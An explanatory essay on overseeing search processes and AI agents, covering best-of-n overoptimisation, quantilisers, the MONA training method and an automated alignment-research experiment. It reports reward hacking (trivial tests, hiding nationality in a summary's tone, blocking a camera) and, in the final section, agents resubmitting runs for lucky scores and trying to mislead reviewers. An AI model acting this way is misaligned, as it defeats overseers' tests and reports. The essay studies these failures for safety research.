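Levin's search involves no chance. It runs programs in a fixed order and finds the same program every time it is given the same problem, but its user has to run it to find out which one. The chess network is at the opposite extreme in how much guidance it has, yet its moves are almost as hard to predict because they depend on millions of learned numbers that no person can follow.

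Guidance can even make a solver easier to predict. Suppose a solver faces the 50-step problem, with four options at each step, and draws each step at random from its policy. If the policy is blind, an observer who knows it has about one chance in 10³⁰ of predicting the solver's next attempt. If the policy gives the right option a probability of 0.99 at every step, the observer can predict the attempt 61 per cent of the time. An observer who doesn't know the policy gets no such benefit and may find both solvers equally hard to predict.

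Lehman and colleagues explain why evolutionary algorithms surprise people by saying that many programs are impossible to predict without running them. This is true of some programs, including many that contain no search, but not of all. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a coin that starts with heads and turns over once a minute. We can know that it will show heads after 100 minutes without picturing the 100 turns. Whether such a shortcut exists depends on the process, and neither blindness nor search rules one out.

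### Is "bounded alignment" the most we can expect?

If nobody can foresee what a capable agent will do, it may seem that nobody can make it reliably safe. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that the most we can expect from an artificial agent with general intelligence is behaviour that is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal – for almost all humans" it affects. He says we should expect no more of it than of well-behaved people and trained animals.

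Minai contrasts two sets of attributes. S-attributes, such as obedience and honesty, make an agent safe. P-attributes make it perform well, and include autonomy, creativity, self-motivation and lifelong learning. He argues that the world is too complicated for anyone to plan an agent's behaviour in advance, so a useful agent must set its own subgoals and find its own methods, which requires P-attributes. But an agent that can imagine and carry out complex plans can also deceive, disobey and cause harm. He concludes that general intelligence is incompatible with perfect alignment.

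The premise about planning is convincing, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. An agent that can deceive people may never do so. People can also sometimes guarantee one property of an agent's behaviour without foreseeing the behaviour itself. A chess program that chooses only from a list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, however surprising its play. The insertion sort will likewise sort lists that nobody has ever seen.

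Minai has a better reason for doubting that anyone could guarantee acceptable behaviour. The rules of chess define a legal move exactly, but people disagree about what is acceptable, and no definition of it covers every situation. Even a completely predictable agent would therefore not always act in ways everyone approved of, though a guarantee against some particular, well-defined harm could still be possible.

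His comparison with animals is less persuasive. Every general intelligence we know of evolved by natural selection, which favoured drives such as self-preservation. Minai expects artificial agents to need similar drives, but also to differ radically from animals in their bodies, senses and ways of thinking. The more they differ, the less we can infer about the limits of their alignment from dogs and people. He also claims that even a robot waiter would need every P-attribute on his list, including self-motivation to pursue its own goals. But he doesn't show why a waiter that only carried out its customers' orders would fail.

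"Almost always" could also mean very different things. Minai thinks there may eventually be billions of these agents. If a billion of them each made 1,000 decisions a day and 99.9999 per cent were acceptable, a million a day would still be unacceptable. Whether that was tolerable would depend on how serious those decisions were.

Developers who can't foresee an agent's actions may still be able to anticipate the kind of trouble it will cause. Suppose an agent with web access meets a restriction it should respect while trying to finish a task. Someone who knows its goal can guess that it might look for a way around the restriction, just as Yudkowsky could guess that his friend would take another road if one were closed, without knowing which road.

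Whether the agent stops depends on whether it reliably aims to respect restrictions. Making its search less blind wouldn't help, since a well-guided agent might find a way around them on its first attempt.

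## What can overseers control in a search they cannot foresee?

People who oversee a search can't always predict what it will find, but they can change what the generator produces, how accurate the test is, how hard the search selects for a high score, and which candidates may act before someone approves them. How accurate the test has to be depends on the generator.

Suppose a test never rejects a good candidate but passes one in every 10,000 bad candidates. If the generator is right once in a million, 100 million trials yield about 100 good candidates and 10,000 bad ones that pass, so about 1 per cent of the accepted candidates are good. If the generator is right once in ten, 100,000 trials yield about 10,000 good candidates and nine bad ones that pass, so over 99.9 per cent of the accepted candidates are good.

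Let p be the generator's chance of being right and a the share of bad candidates that pass. The odds that an accepted candidate is good are then

p / ((1 − p) × a) to 1.

When p, the share of candidates that are good, is small, halving it halves the odds that an accepted candidate is good, unless a, the share of bad candidates that pass the test, halves too. A blinder generator therefore needs a stricter test. If only one candidate in a million is good, the test must pass only about one bad candidate in 100 million for 99 per cent of accepted candidates to be good.

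The calculation assumes that a better generator's bad candidates are no more likely to pass the test than a worse generator's. That may be false if developers trained the generator on the test, because training rewards whatever passes. If a tenth of the one-in-ten generator's bad candidates passed, only 53 per cent of the accepted candidates would be good. Overseers can relax the test if the generator's guidance favours good candidates rather than high scores.

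### Control and creativity in the generator

Overseers can forbid whole classes of candidates, for example by letting a chess program choose only from a list of legal moves. This does not slow the search if good candidates are as common among the permitted ones as among the forbidden ones. But if the only solution is forbidden, the search will never find it.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses a case where the boundary is especially hard to draw. In an open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions, such as competition or a reward for novelty, that might lead to something valuable, but doesn't specify the product. Evolution, the model for this, selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence. The search may also produce inner optimisers with goals of their own, just as evolution produced people who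 use birth control.

Ecoffet and his co-authors compare two societies that are trying to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. The free society is more likely to succeed, but also more likely to spread the knowledge needed to make weapons. Ecoffet and his co-authors don't know how to combine the benefits of the first society with the safety of the second, and they offer few confident recommendations.

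Their biological examples include a success and a failure. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, whereas cane toads released in Australia damaged wildlife and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve. The fox breeders could check tameness in every generation and choose the parents of the next, but nobody had that kind of control over the toads.

It is also difficult to find good candidates without ever trying a catastrophic one. Suppose one robot controller in 100 would wreck the robot. A blind search that runs 1,000 controllers will wreck it about ten times. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous controllers in advance reduces the chance of any wreck to about one in ten. If the filter also discards 30 per cent of the good controllers, the search has to generate about 1.4 times as many candidates to find as many good ones. The filter is a form of guidance,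 so it fails where nobody knows what a dangerous controller looks like. Running the trials in a simulator avoids the damage, but a controller that works there may fail on a real robot.

Overseers may also have to keep changing the limits. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that guidance that suits an open-ended system early on can stop working as the system develops.

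### Exact tests and proxies

A machine-checked proof is the best protection against a poor generator. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, no matter how convincing the proof looks or whether it came from an expert or a program listing strings of symbols. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, as Szeider did for OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The main limitation is that someone has to state the goal formally, and nobody knows how to do that for a goal such as "give good advice".

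Most other tests are proxies, which measure something related to what people want. A proxy can be accurate on ordinary candidates and still be unsafe to search against. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of tests for robot controllers, sets a stricter standard, requiring that a test have no errors a search can reach. Training against a test also moves the candidates towards the region where the test is wrong, so a correction that works now may stop working after another round of training. The survey suggests measuring this with tests not used in training.

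*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows how developers can look for such errors before training. It compares automatic tests of written explanations with an exact measure of how faithful the explanations are. A test that checked only whether an explanation contained the right decision scored the worse of two explanations higher 50.4 per cent of the time, which is about chance. A test of whether the cited evidence was sufficient was wrong 20.8 per cent of the time. It didn't penalise padding, so it scored explanations that cited everything too highly.

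Stricter tests usually reject some good candidates too. If tightening a test makes it reject nine good candidates in ten, the search needs ten times as many trials, or 3.3 more bits. Making a test stricter also doesn't help when it lacks the relevant information, as with Christiano's inaccessible information.

### Selecting the best of n

Best-of-n selection samples n answers and keeps the one that scores highest on a proxy, which serves as the test. A larger n selects more strongly for high proxy scores.

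Researchers measure this pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's usual answers and the selected ones. It works much like guidance. For each answer, take log(p/p₀), where p₀ is the chance that the model writes it in one attempt and p is the chance that best-of-n returns it. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the answers that best-of-n returns. The usual formula for it is

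log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits.

To derive it, let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single attempt, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An answer wins if the other n − 1 attempts all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n attempts could be the winner. So p/p₀ is n × uⁿ⁻¹, and its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. The winner's log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

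Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula gives an upper limit, which can be far above the true value. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability 0.5, selection can at most make the better one certain, which is a change of one bit however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the answers are so varied that the same one rarely comes up twice.

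Even with a perfect test, generating more answers brings diminishing returns. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard result that, if quality follows a normal distribution, the best of n answers is on average at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The table gives the actual averages and the chance that at least one of the n answers is bad but gets a top score, if the model writes such an answer once in 1,000 attempts.

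| n | Selection pressure, by the formula | Average gain with a perfect test | Chance of meeting the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 bits | 1.5 standard deviations | 1% |
| 100 | 5.2 bits | 2.5 standard deviations | 10% |
| 1,000 | 8.5 bits | 3.2 standard deviations | 63% |
| 10,000 | 11.8 bits | 3.9 standard deviations | over 99.9% |

The last column shows the optimiser's curse. Ten answers will probably miss the flaw, but 10,000 will almost always include it. Capping n does little harm when good answers are common, but when only one answer in a million is good, a search that stops at 100 will nearly always fail.

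### Measured overoptimisation

Overoptimisation happens when selecting harder for a proxy makes the real result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 family. A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of people to label answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then selected answers using a small model's scores and checked how the large model rated them.

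The large model's ratings first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain from best-of-n closely followed

d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the small reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

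Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning did not improve the trade-off, and had much the same effect as stopping early. Reinforcement learning also reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human and up to 8,192 answers per question. Their theory says that the real gain can grow only as fast as

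√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the overseers allow. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further selection has no more information about people's preferences to draw on. The measured peaks fitted √log M much better than M or √M, though for the smallest proxy log M fitted about equally well. More data is a slow remedy under this law. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40 per cent.

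Whether a larger n does harm depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a score that equals the true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a larger n keeps helping. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the benefit levels off. If extreme errors are more common still, the highest scores eventually carry no information about quality, and best-of-n does no better than picking at random. It can do worse than random if bad answers have the most variable scores.

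They then examined 13 reward models on five public sets of tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. With one reward model, accuracy was highest at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With another, accuracy was already lower at n = 2 than with no selection, and had fallen by 16.5 points by n = 32. Overoptimisation was serious where it occurred, but uncommon at this modest level of selection.

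As a remedy, Gui and colleagues used questions with known answers to choose a cap on n, then tested it on other questions. The cap raised accuracy by about 9 points in the six bad cases and by less than 1 point across all 65. Developers need correct answers to set such a cap, and it offers no guarantee for values of n they have not tested.

Overoptimisation also occurs in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system that proposes several short sequences of movements, predicts where each would lead, and chooses the one with the best score for safety and progress. As the number of proposals rose from 5 to 50, the chosen sequences scored higher but were worse.

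### Quantilisers

*New paper* (MIRI, 2015) announced the quantiliser, a more general way to limit selection that MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor had proposed. The example is an agent that must make money on the stock market and is indifferent to whether it causes a crash. If the most profitable action would cause a crash, an agent that maximises profit will take it.

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as the actions that human traders normally take. It ranks these actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. In the exact definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), an action with base probability P(x) has probability P(x)/q if it is above the cut-off and zero if it is below. (Actions tied at the cut-off share whatever probability remains.) No action can become more than 1/q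 times as likely as before. It follows that, for any kind of harm,

expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution) / q.

Suppose one normal action in a million would crash the market, and q is 1 per cent. Even if every such action is in the top 1 per cent, the quantiliser has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking one in each decision. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. But over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one crash could reach 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the base distribution.

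The same bound limits what a quantiliser can achieve. With q at 1 per cent, it can add at most 6.6 bits of guidance to what the base distribution provides. If one normal action in a million would solve a problem, the quantiliser finds a solution at most once in 10,000 attempts. It could therefore improve on ordinary human work, but would rarely solve a problem that people almost never solve.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being safe, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted one would come from. If the agent quantilises each step of a plan separately, with q at 10 per cent, a particular sequence of 20 steps could become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilising over whole plans avoids this problem but requires a trustworthy distribution over them.

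Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimisation would reduce an agent's performance too much, because it restricts all of the agent's planning and not just the harmful part. That seems right for agents that must solve new problems. Performance would fall less on routine work, where the base distribution already contains many good actions.

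### Approving each step

Overseers can inspect a proof or a design before anyone uses it. But an agent that acts in the world as it searches may do harm before anyone can inspect its work. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) warns that immediate action magnifies the danger of open-ended systems. Requiring approval for every action is slow, since a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need almost 17 hours for 1,000 actions. It also fails when steps that look harmless individually do harm together.

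Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to stop agents from learning such combinations. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an early step if it helps the agent get reward by cheating later. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that the overseer expects to help. The overseer gives this approval during training, so the trained agent doesn't have to ask before it acts.

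In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the task. With MONA, whether the code passed no longer affected how the model learned to write tests. The model scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, more thorough ones.

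In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model didn't do this, and did about as well as is possible without knowing nationality. The ordinary model still hid nationality in its summaries in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it, so the hiding was not caused by a penalty for mentions.

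In the simplest experiment, an agent on a grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01, so the agent scored higher by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes if this took fewer than 100 extra steps. The agent learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA.

Under MONA, agents won't learn good strategies that their overseers can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In the grid experiment, however, agents could still perform well with quite inaccurate approval if training also accounted for the next few steps.

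MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. It also fails if approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model completed the loan task, the model learned to hide nationality again. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm and monitoring was enough. Agents have since become much more capable, which weakens that reason.

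### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that combined several of these measures. AI agents searched for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests.

Other agents first surveyed the published research. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel on each problem, repeating the same cycle for up to 48 hours:

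1. Read the survey and the results so far, then propose a training method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which checks it against the paper and the rules. Agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes.
5. Send the model to a separate program for scoring, and share the result with the other agents.

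The search was far from blind. On the flattery problem, 98 per cent of the proposals used one approach from the published research. In a single comparison on that problem, removing the survey lowered the best result from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent of the possible improvement.

The test combined the improvements on three to five benchmarks into one score by taking their geometric mean. If a model improved by 90 per cent of the possible amount on two benchmarks and did not improve on a third, its overall score was zero, whereas an ordinary average would have been 60 per cent. The agents therefore could not raise the score by neglecting a benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

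The best methods achieved between 26 per cent (flattery) and 96 per cent (exploiting flawed goals) of the possible improvement. Some of this could be luck, because the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem. Even if 150 methods were equally good, random noise would put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

The researchers therefore kept one benchmark per problem hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the top method still beat the untrained model. Methods that did well on them also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always improved behaviour in conversations with an automated auditor. But when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which is good evidence for using several different tests.

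The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers had offered ideas for. The agents had an advantage, though, because they could revise their methods after seeing scores and the researchers could not.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This result is weaker evidence of a general improvement, because the agents were optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these figures.

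Another monitor checked all 1,601 attempts for cheating and found it in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which amounts to best-of-n selection on noise. In ten, an agent used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts belonged to more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

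The true rate could be higher, since the figure includes only the cheating the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might interfere with the scoring or choose which runs to report. The method also needs a benchmark for each kind of bad behaviour, and it needs quick results, because agents can test far fewer remedies in the same time if a problem appears only after days of work.
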